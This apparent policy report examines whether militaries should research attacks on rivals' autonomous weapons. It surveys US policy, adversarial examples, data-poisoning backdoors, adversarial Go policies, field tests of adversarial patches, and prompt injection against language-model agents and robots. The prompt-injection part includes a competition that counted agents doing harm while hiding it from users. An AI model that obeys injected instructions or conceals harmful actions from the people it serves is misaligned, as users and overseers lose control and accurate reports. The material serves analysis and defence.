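# Should militaries research attacks on rivals' autonomous weapons?

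## What counter-autonomy research is and what the dispute is about

Counter-autonomy is any method that makes an opponent's autonomous system fail at its task. An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts on its own within limits that people have set. A military can counter one by blowing it up, by jamming it, by feeding its sensors a false picture, or by giving its operators reason to stop trusting it. Attack research is the narrower work of finding weaknesses in a rival's autonomous systems and developing ways to exploit them. A military needs this research to make a truck look like something else to a drone's software, but not to shoot at the drone.

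Governments are interested in counter-autonomy research because they expect rivals to field weapons that find and strike targets with little human control. Knowing how those weapons fail could be valuable in a war. The dispute is about whether a state should look for these failures and what it should do with the ones it finds.

### Autonomous weapons and remotely piloted drones

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most drones over Ukraine do not meet that definition. The most common type since Russia's full-scale invasion has been the first-person-view drone. *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes it as a simple quadcopter, a remote control station and a pair of goggles. It costs roughly $200 to $1,000. The operator sees what the drone sees, picks the target and steers towards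 it over a radio link, which is the obvious thing to attack.

Russia's V2U has no such link to cut. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms*, a September 2026 essay, that Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer running AI decision-making software inside recovered V2Us. Variants from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication, which indicates that no operator controlled them after launch. To stop such a drone without destroying it, an opponent has to interfere with its camera, its navigation or the software that interprets its images.

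Some weapons are hard to place in either of these two categories. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* calls the drone fully autonomous, citing Ukrainian investigators who found no radio antenna and concluded that it chose its own final target. McAuliffe calls the same strike partly autonomous because operators had picked the general area. The drone counts as an autonomous weapon under the definition above, since software made the final choice of target. The Pentagon has trouble with the term too, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what it means.

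Such weapons were still uncommon in late 2026. No reliable counts exist, but McAuliffe cites reports that drones with AI guidance make up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI in the field performed separate functions, such as recognising a target or flying the last stretch towards it, and typically did not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging targets. Defense Daily reported that Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at CSIS, told a webinar late in 2026 that drone autonomy still fell short of its promise.

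In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, the United States says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg story published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. For now, therefore, attack research is mostly preparation for weapons that rivals have begun to field in small numbers.

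### The Defense Science Board's 2020 report

The Defense Science Board (2020), a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, makes the fullest public American case for preparing. In a 2016 study, the Board had concluded that the Defense Department should speed up its own use of autonomy while preparing to counter its adversaries' use of it. In June 2018 Michael Griffin, then the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a task force on countering adversaries' autonomy, Inside Defense reported. The task force finished in September 2020. The Board publicly lists only the executive summary and asks readers to contact it for the full report.

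The summary defines autonomous systems broadly, as physical or digital systems that can act under "delegated and bounded authority". A logistics program can qualify as well as a missile, and so can a single automatic function inside an otherwise manual machine. Counter-autonomy is similarly broad and includes physically destroying systems, confusing their sensors, poisoning their data (corrupting the examples from which they learn), launching cyber attacks, and trying to make human operators lose trust in them. The Board also includes what it calls counter-counter autonomy, which means keeping American systems working when an adversary tries the same things on them. It urges the United States to protect its own systems "while we discover and prepare to exploit vulnerabilities and brittleness in adversary systems". Brittleness here means a tendency to fail abruptly when conditions change.

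The task force struggled to find programmes with this focus anywhere in the US government. It found a heavy emphasis on fielding American autonomous systems and very little attention to countering foreign ones. The one major exception was defence against drones, which had many programmes. The Board considered that work critical but too narrow to prepare for future systems, which could appear on land, at sea, under water, in space and in computer networks. It acknowledged that existing capabilities might be adequate against some autonomous threats.

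Its first recommendation was that the department appoint one senior official for counter-autonomy, separate from the leaders of autonomy programmes and equal to them in authority, "to ensure independent thinking". The worry was probably that an office that exists to buy autonomous weapons has little reason to study how they fail. The Board also wanted a community of specialists modelled on the one for stealth and counter-stealth, presumably because people who make aircraft hard to detect and people who try to detect them learn from each other.

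The Board proposed that the armed services create an opposing force, a unit that plays the enemy in exercises, to mimic an adversary's autonomy. It also proposed red teams, groups that attack a system to expose its faults, working across land, sea, air and the other domains. It wanted the services to modify existing weapons for the task, and their laboratories and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to start dedicated research. Further recommendations covered testing American systems against attack throughout their service life, rules for exports and imports, and recruitment.

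The Board withheld its recommendation on intelligence as sensitive, although intelligence agencies would do much of the work of learning how a foreign weapon functions. The public text endorses exploiting rivals' weaknesses but does not show how far the Board thought peacetime preparation should go. It is also not a neutral assessment of whether to do the work at all. The department asked for gaps in its capabilities and ways to fill them, and the task force, whose co-chairs came from the contractor Leidos and the toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker, provided both. The executive summary discusses rivals' countermeasures but no other ways they might respond.

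### What the United States has done since

DARPA has since started a programme on part of this problem. Researchers have confirmed, mostly in simulations or controlled physical tests, that attackers can poison a model's data, mislead it with specially made physical patches, or steal a copy of it. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* states that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the danger to AI on a battlefield remained "largely unknown". SABER is meant to build a model red team with the tools and skill to assess that danger. Its manager, the army officer Nathaniel Bastian, said in March 2025 that there was no well-developed way to check AI-enabled systems already on the battlefield for vulnerabilities, according to DARPA.

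The programme's test conditions are harder than in a typical laboratory study. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance by laser, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors, since fooling one camera may achieve little if another sensor still registers the object. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers know about the system, to see what difference this makes. SABER's stated aim is to protect the AI that American forces use, but its results on attackers' knowledge would be just as useful to someone planning to attack a foreign system, since attackers usually know less about those.

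Congress has also focused mainly on protection. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets US defence policy each year, and the fiscal year 2026 version took effect in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI, and the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* lists model tampering, extraction and supply-chain attacks among the threats to address. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1507 prevents the Secretary of Defense from eliminating certain red teams without a certification to Congress. The same summary describes a ban on the department's use of Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean AI, which the Secretary may waive case by case for research and evaluation. An American military laboratory would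 apparently need such a waiver to test a Chinese model for faults.

Section 1535 comes closer to attack research. It creates a steering committee of senior officials whose duties include studying how adversaries might use advanced AI and developing "counter-artificial intelligence strategies to defend against such use" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The phrase does not specify whether these strategies may include attacks. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, warn that it has no dedicated staff or budget and may meet only three or four times before then. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public sign that the department had set it up.

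A proposal for the following year's act is much more direct. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), offered by a North Carolina congressman in June 2026, calls for an analytical cell to identify flaws in adversaries' AI "that could be exploited to maintain United States military advantage". The cell would keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes. A separate classified research programme would develop countermeasures against rivals' AI-enabled capabilities, including autonomous weapons. The amendment is not law. The House passed its version of the wider bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

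The Senate committee's draft of the bill also focuses on the US military's own weapons. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their methods. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

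The department has moved away from the Board's advice on leadership. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for both offensive and defensive unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to reach initial capability by October 2027. The command's mission statement, as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026), is about building and sustaining unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, and does not mention countering a rival's.

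Counter-drone work remains the active exception. A memo Hegseth signed two days before the announcement sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The imbalance the Board described in 2020 therefore seems to persist, at least in public, though secret programmes may have narrowed it.

### Four policies

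A state deciding how far to go has four broad options. Each one below adds something to the one above it.

| Policy | What the state does | Closest American example |
|---|---|---|
| No attack research | Relies on general defences such as guns and missiles, and on ordinary reliability tests of its own weapons | The neglect that the Defense Science Board described in 2020, outside counter-drone work |
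| Testing only its own systems | Attacks its own autonomous systems to find and repair their faults | SABER |
| Studying rivals' weaknesses for warning and defence | Examines foreign systems, or copies of them, to warn its forces and design protection | The opposing force that the Board recommended |
| Developing and fielding attacks | Turns the findings into equipment and tactics, and keeps units ready to use them | The countermeasure programme in Harrigan's amendment |

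These categories overlap. A technique that fools the camera of an American test vehicle may also fool a foreign one, so a state that tests only its own systems still gains some ability to attack those of other states. Camouflage is also hard to classify, because a pattern that hides a truck from a drone's software both protects the truck and deceives the drone. It belongs with warning and defence as long as it only shields the forces that carry it, while equipment that actively disables or misdirects a rival's weapon belongs with fielded attacks.

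Supporters of attack research argue that rivals will build autonomous weapons anyway, and that a military that hasn't studied how these weapons fail will have to learn in combat. Finding weaknesses in peacetime could help it protect its troops and perhaps stop some weapons without killing anyone. Chinese military authors also write about countering AI, so restraint by one side might leave that side behind.

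Opponents reply that rivals fix the weaknesses they discover, and may do so by giving their weapons more autonomy and less human supervision. Defensive research can also look to rivals like preparation for attack, which gives them a reason to speed up their own work. In a crisis, a deceived weapon might strike the wrong target, and a government that feared losing control of its weapons might use them early.

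## Why autonomous systems have weaknesses that can be exploited

Attack research has value only if rivals' weapons have weaknesses that an opponent can find and exploit. An autonomous weapon takes over a sequence of tasks from a human crew. It senses its surroundings, recognises objects in the data, decides what to do, coordinates with other machines and reports to a human, although some weapons skip the last two steps. Each step relies on the output of the previous one, so an early error tends to carry through to the end.

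### How each step can fail

Sensing fails when an opponent blocks a signal or imitates it. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and an attacker can transmit messages for a ship that does not exist. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) reports sea trials of software that helps operators on shore understand what is around an autonomous vessel. The defence compared radar, camera images and AIS messages with each other. It cut the losses from successful spoofing (imitated signals) and adversarial patches (patterns that mislead image software) by up to 100%, but cut those from multi-pronged attacks that slightly altered the input data by at most 35%. Well-placed false AIS messages, combined with a small object such as a buoy that showed up on radar and camera, still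 deceived a more basic system that used the same sensors together.

Autonomous systems recognize objects by matching patterns. Comiter (2019) explains in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* that a model trained on photographs of stop signs learns patterns of pixels, such as large areas of red, and has no concept of a sign. A few pieces of tape in the right places can disrupt those patterns, though a person would still see a stop sign.

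If a language model makes the decisions, an opponent can also try to give it orders. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in view of drones and vehicles run by models that interpret both images and text. In simulation, the signs misdirected a system for tracking objects from the air in up to 95.5% of attempts, a driving system in 81.8% and a drone making an emergency landing in 72.8%. On a real robot vehicle, the rate was at least 87%. The signs' colours mattered as well as their wording. The driving system ignored a sign reading "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing, but obeyed the same word in different colours.

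The attackers in these tests could not see inside the models, but they could query them and knew their standing instructions. Few militaries would know as much about a rival's drone. Simpler recognition software is immune to this attack because it does not read instructions, so a more sophisticated planner can introduce a weakness that a cruder weapon lacks.

Machines need communication links to coordinate. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* lists disabling data relays among the ways to attack military AI, and a group of drones that loses its relay may act on old or incomplete information. False messages are another danger. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model processes, such as an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect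 Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have built injections that spread by themselves from one AI agent to the next. Weapons that exchanged messages in plain language could in principle have the same problem.

The reports that autonomous systems send to humans can be wrong too. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which an attack generally counted only if an AI agent did something harmful and gave no hint of it in its final message. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times. Comiter describes how an attacker could trigger so many false alarms that operators lose faith in a working system and switch it off. The Atlantic Council considers people the most vulnerable element, since they fall for phishing and may lose skills as machines take over their tasks. Russia's V2U drones that lack a radio link avoid attacks on reporting, but they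 also have no operator who might notice that something has gone wrong.

### The mathematics of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a simple recipe for making one, the fast gradient sign method:

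x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

x is the original input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of every pixel, and x′ is the altered input. L is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number in x increased slightly. The sign function replaces each entry in the gradient with +1 for a rise, −1 for a fall or 0 for no change. ε is the size of the change to each number. The attacker therefore makes every pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever makes the model's answer worse.

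A simple linear model shows why such small changes matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results to get a score, and reports a truck if the score is above zero. An attacker shifts every input by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Together the shifts lower the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0, so a truck that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2 and the model no longer reports it. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.03.

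Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this effect as ε·m·n, where ε is the size of the change to each input, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The effect on the score grows with n, while the change to each pixel stays just as small. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

Neural networks are not linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave much like them because designers build them that way to make training easier. When they tested the recipe on images of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

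Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict the explanation. The networks were clearly non-linear even very close to an ordinary image, and more so in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack recipe works whichever explanation is right, but as long as researchers disagree about the cause, designers have no obvious way to remove it.

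### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attacker needs the model itself to calculate the gradient ∇L. An attack designed with full knowledge of the target is called a white-box attack, and one designed without access to the target's inner workings is called a black-box attack. Black-box attacks are possible partly because attacks designed on one model tend to work on others, a property called transfer.

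Goodfellow and colleagues thought that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change to an image that fools one model usually fools the others. Any large enough change in roughly the right direction will work, so the attacker does not need to find an exact one. To test this, they fooled a deep network and gave the same images to a much simpler, linear one. When both networks were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to examples it has learned, agreed with the deep network's mistakes 54.3% of the time. An attacker who builds a surrogate, meaning a copy or stand-in for a rival's system, would therefore benefit from imitating how the original works as well as what it does.

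### Corrupted training data and unfamiliar conditions

An opponent who can reach the training data can plant errors before the weapon exists. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe two methods. Attackers can relabel some examples so that the model learns to classify harmful items as harmless. They can also add examples that contain a hidden trigger. In one demonstration, a model read ordinary stop signs correctly but mistook them for speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square. Normal testing would probably miss such a backdoor, because the model works correctly until the trigger appears.

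Developers give attackers an opening when they use public datasets and ready-made models. Smith and Ingram also point to the compression of models to fit small onboard computers. Researchers have made models in which compression triggers malicious behaviour. A military that collects its own footage and trains its own models would be harder to attack this way, and the attacker would need to gain access long before the fighting started.

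Models can also fail without any tampering, when conditions differ from those in the training data. Comiter points out that an attacker can invent endless variations that a finite dataset does not contain. A model may still assign high confidence to its answers on such unfamiliar inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained to read digits. The network classified 98.35% of them as a digit with a probability above one half, and its average confidence was 92.8%. An RBF network made no such mistakes, but such networks are poor at recognising objects that look different from their training examples.

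Smoke, snow or unfamiliar netting might cause errors in a drone trained on clear footage of vehicles. An opponent could try all of these without knowing anything about the model, but could not be sure they would work.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such faults persist in a highly capable system. The system was KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The researchers trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary had grey-box access, meaning it could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position but could not see the network's weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

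The first adversary got KataGo to end games early while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, meaning without looking ahead at possible continuations. The team blocked this tactic with a rule about passing and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then dropped sharply just before the capture.

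Searching more positions helped KataGo, but it still lost most games to the ring attack. The attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is already superhuman play, and 72% when it examined 10 million. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary had not learned to play Go well and lost to human amateurs.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against a second superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

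KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old adversary then almost stopped winning, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was a longer course of the same retraining. The original adversary never beat the resulting program, but it won 92% of games after being retrained with 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. A different adversary used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

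Next, the team alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to attacks it had already faced, but new variants of the ring attack beat it in 90% and 81% of games. The variant that won 81% needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Its win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions.

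The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a common design for processing images, with a newer design called a vision transformer. The new version lost 78% of games to another ring attack, even with a great deal of search, so the old network design was not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains against itself and so rarely meets an opponent with different habits.

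The experiments show that a system can perform excellently on average and still make gross errors that an opponent can trigger on purpose. They also show that blocking a known attack is much easier than removing the fault behind it. However, training the attackers over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. A defender able to run far more rounds might eventually make new attacks require too much computing power to be practical.

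Experiments with a board game are weaker evidence about weapons. The attackers in these experiments could query an exact copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and the copy never changed. A military would seldom have such access to a foreign drone's software, and it could not lose thousands of practice battles while developing an attack. Go also has no weather, sensor noise or second sensor to check the first. KataGo's fault may come from learning through self-play, whereas software that recognises vehicles usually learns from labelled images. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

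In other ways, a weapon is easier to attack than a Go program. An attacker in Go can make only legal moves, while an opponent on a battlefield can alter almost anything the weapon senses. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues expect open-ended tasks to be even harder to defend than Go.

### Whether newer models and agents are harder to fool

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show progress in resisting attacks, mainly older ones. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), researchers used a different, openly available model to alter pairs of images and captions, then asked small OpenAI models whether each pair matched. One established attack fooled the two GPT-4.1 models about 69% of the time and the two GPT-5 models 33% and 47% of the time.

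Better attacks reverse much of that gain. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used open models to design subtle changes to images, without querying the commercial models they targeted. The altered images led GPT-5 to describe something like the attackers' chosen scene in 93% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64%. The best earlier method had succeeded on Claude in only 20% of cases, which suggests that Claude's apparent resistance was partly due to weak attacks.

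The test counted a fairly loose resemblance to the chosen scene as success. All three of the scene's keywords appeared in only 19%, 16% and 10% of the descriptions. This would matter on a battlefield, because an attacker hiding a truck only needs the model to misidentify it, but an attacker drawing fire onto a decoy needs the model to identify it as a particular target.

Giving a model time to reason offers only limited protection. The same method succeeded 81% of the time against OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking. In an example from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), o3 called part of an altered image "glitchy" and inspected it, but its final answer stayed close to what the attackers wanted.

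Agents have improved more clearly at resisting manipulation. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested online shopping agents in settings designed to steer them away from the best purchase for their user. With little reasoning, GPT-5 never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 did so 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%. The models still did worse than when they made the same choices without being steered.

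In Dziemian and colleagues' prompt-injection competition, attackers fooled all 13 models, but in only 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks from that competition worked on recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. The team, at Google DeepMind, then built an automated attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes while they search for an injection that works. It could reliably fool even models that had resisted human attackers, and more capable attacking agents succeeded more often against every target. The team had switched off the protective software that surrounds Gemini and used mostly harmless goals, so the results apply to the models themselves, not the products people use.

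*RIPA* (2026) tested whether robots controlled by language models, a closer parallel to autonomous weapons, would follow instructions injected by attackers. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) followed them every time. A model with 8 billion resisted openly worded commands but not those disguised by their formatting. The larger model's failure shows that size alone does not protect a robot, but the test included only one model of each size, so it does not show that small models are safer.

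A state therefore cannot count on an old attack working against a rival's new weapon, and the rival cannot assume that a newer model is safe. Drones may not get some of the gains because they have little time or computing power for long reasoning.

### Whether the vulnerabilities are new in kind

Comiter argues that attacks on AI differ fundamentally from ordinary cyberattacks, which usually exploit correctable mistakes by programmers or users. Attacks on AI exploit the way the model learns, which no simple patch can fix. They may not require a computer, since tape on a sign can be enough.

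By contrast, an Atlantic Council report written with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist concludes that military AI adds no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability to existing cyber risks. Attackers can steal a model by hacking, corrupt its data, jam its sensors or destroy the computers it runs on, all of which have precedents. But armed forces that depend on AI have more to lose when it fails, and its speed and opacity leave more room for human error.

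Smith and Ingram write that an attacker who already has access to the network will often find it more practical to hack the AI's software than to calculate an adversarial example, and that attacks from academic papers may fail in real conditions. They also think AI gives hackers new aims, such as flooding a system with false positives instead of stealing its data.

The council is largely right that the methods of attacking autonomous systems are old. Even fooling their pattern-matching has a precedent, and Comiter's own example is the inflatable tanks that misled German reconnaissance before D-Day. But Comiter makes the stronger case that these weaknesses are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. Programmers can usually fix a bug once they know about it, whereas retraining KataGo stopped one version of the ring attack and left others open.

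This affects who should do attack research. Cyber units could handle the hacking. Electronic warfare specialists, who use radio energy to jam, deceive or locate an opponent's equipment, could handle much of the interference with sensors and communications links. Finding inputs that mislead a model requires people who understand how models learn, which supports at least part of the Defense Science Board's proposal for a dedicated community of specialists.

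## How weaknesses are found, and how well attacks work outside the laboratory

A military can't easily get the kind of access to a rival's weapon that the Go researchers had to KataGo, so it collects intelligence, examines captured equipment and builds a surrogate. It then designs an attack and tests it outdoors. Many attacks fail in the outdoor test, but most published research stops before that step.

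### From intelligence to a surrogate

Attackers need intelligence on which sensors a weapon carries, how high it flies and what software interprets its data. Some of this is easy to guess. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of the risks to the Pentagon's AI by the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues pointed out that anyone who learned of an image-recognition system could be fairly sure it used a convolutional network. That guess is less reliable now that many designers use transformers instead.

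Captured equipment can settle such questions, as the recovered V2U drones did for Ukrainian analysts. A working system is more useful than wreckage because researchers can show it pictures and record how it responds. With enough queries, an attacker can reconstruct some of a model's training data, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). But a crash may destroy the memory, encryption may protect it, and researchers learn only about the software version the captured system carried.

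Finding weaknesses is easier for civilian researchers than for militaries. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who buys the same drone as the target and reverse-engineers it. A rival's newest weapon is not for sale, so a military will often have to build a surrogate from incomplete information.

RAND ran a small test of how much it matters when an attacker lacks information about the target model. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. They trained a simple model that classified 73% of the pictures correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. One attack was white-box, meaning that it used full knowledge of the target. For the other four, they calculated the changes to the pictures on surrogate models, which they had trained with differing amounts of knowledge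 about the target.

| What the attacker knew | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The model's design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box attack) | 18% |

Guessing at random would score 10%, so even the black-box attacker, who knew nothing about the model, had made it almost useless. An attacker with perfect knowledge lowered its accuracy by only ten more percentage points. When the team blurred the black-box attacker's training pictures to imitate a rival with a different camera, the model's accuracy rose slightly, to 20%.

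A surrogate built for a real attack would probably do worse. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the surrogate closely resembled the target because the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike. The attacker in the experiment could also change every pixel of the digital image, which in a war would mean breaking into the rival's computers. Smith and Ingram noted that an intruder with that access would often find ordinary hacking more practical.

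### Designing a pattern that works more than once

Without access to the rival's computers, an attacker has to change the scene a drone films, for example by fixing a printed pattern to a truck. The pattern's designer does not know the height or angle from which the drone will film it, so the same pattern has to work from every height and angle.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) attacked a model that labels every pixel of an aerial picture by placing decals two metres wide on simulated vehicles. Printable patterns designed separately for each of 24 pictures succeeded on all 24. A single printable pattern meant for every vehicle and height succeeded on 42% of the same pictures. The tailored patterns also made the model miss 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, compared with 3% for the general pattern,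 which did little more than hide what lay under it.

Nobody could use the tailored patterns in a war, because the attacker would need the picture taken by the drone before printing the decal. They show why striking pictures in research papers can be a poor guide to what an army could field.

Outdoor testing needs full-size vehicles, realistic distances and changing light. It also needs a comparison with an ordinary decal of the same size, since any large decal changes how a vehicle looks. When Shrestha and colleagues tested attacks on software that draws boxes around vehicles, the ordinary decal accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent successes. A military that skipped this comparison could spend a lot of money on a computed pattern that worked barely better than an ordinary decal.

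### RAND's jeep test

In the RAND study's scenario, an opponent tries to hide something valuable from American surveillance. The surveillance combines photographs, radar and intercepted communications. AI screens the data, and people check whatever it finds. RAND studied only hiding and left decoys for later work.

For the main field test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. The researchers knew everything about the three detection models they were attacking. When they pasted their patterns into digital images, detection rates fell almost to zero. They then attached printed patterns to the jeep. At about 100 feet, the models drew boxes around two parts of the jeep, as if it were two objects. Higher up, the camera could not resolve the patterns, so they had no effect.

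Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a harsher assessment in the team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, reporting that they could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". The patches were meant to produce many false detections and distract the software from real objects nearby. The longer report apparently counts any disruption of the bounding boxes as an effect, but by either account the patches did not hide the jeep from the software.

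Hartnett and colleagues mainly blamed scale. In a digital check, shrinking a pattern to 89.5% of its original size was enough to cancel its effect, and the printed versions had changed size far more. One pattern was 160 pixels wide and designed for satellite images in which each pixel covers 0.3 metres, so it corresponded to an object 48 metres across. The team printed it on paper about 1.2 metres wide, 40 times smaller. The design process had varied the size of only one of the patterns, and only between half and double.

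The jeep test therefore put the attacker at a disadvantage that better design could partly remove. Zhang and colleagues doubted that better design would help much, even with far greater resources. They estimated that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft would take patterns at least the size of a football field, which is too large for moving vehicles.

That estimate concerns aircraft flying at around 25,000 feet and filming from far away. An attack drone has to fly up to its target, so it passes through the last 100 feet. A pattern that is useless against a surveillance aircraft might still confuse an attack drone, though perhaps only for a second or two before impact.

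### Why hiding has to work almost all the time

Suppose a pattern stops a drone's software from recognising a vehicle in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the software still recognises the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues argued that a clever program could join these scattered detections into an accurate track of the vehicle.

If a pattern works on 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second, and each frame is an independent trial, the chance of staying hidden is 74% for one second, 5% for ten seconds and about one in 70 million for a minute. For an even chance of staying hidden for a minute, the pattern would have to work on 99.96% of frames.

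RAND's figure wrongly assumes that frames are independent. Consecutive frames look nearly the same, so a pattern that works on one will probably work on the next. Failures would come in runs, when the vehicle turns or the light changes. With a success rate of about 99%, a vehicle could be hidden for five minutes and then exposed for three seconds, giving the defender one sustained look instead of brief glimpses throughout.

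The defender also cannot act on every detection, because its software sometimes mistakes a shed for a truck. Waiting for several detections in a row avoids many false alarms but gives the pattern a better chance of working. How long the drone films the target matters too. Under RAND's assumption, a weapon with only three seconds to find the vehicle would miss it 40% of the time. The 3.3-second figure is therefore strong evidence that the pattern would not hide a vehicle from a surveillance drone that can circle for an hour, but much weaker evidence that it would fail against a weapon that makes one fast pass.

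### Radar, voices and combined sensors

RAND's other tests also suggested that simple methods could match or beat sophisticated ones. One test involved synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through vegetation and builds an image from the echoes of many radar pulses sent along a flight path. The researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal devices that reflect radar strongly and show up as bright spots. They trained a model to find and identify military vehicles in radar images and scored it from 0 to 100.

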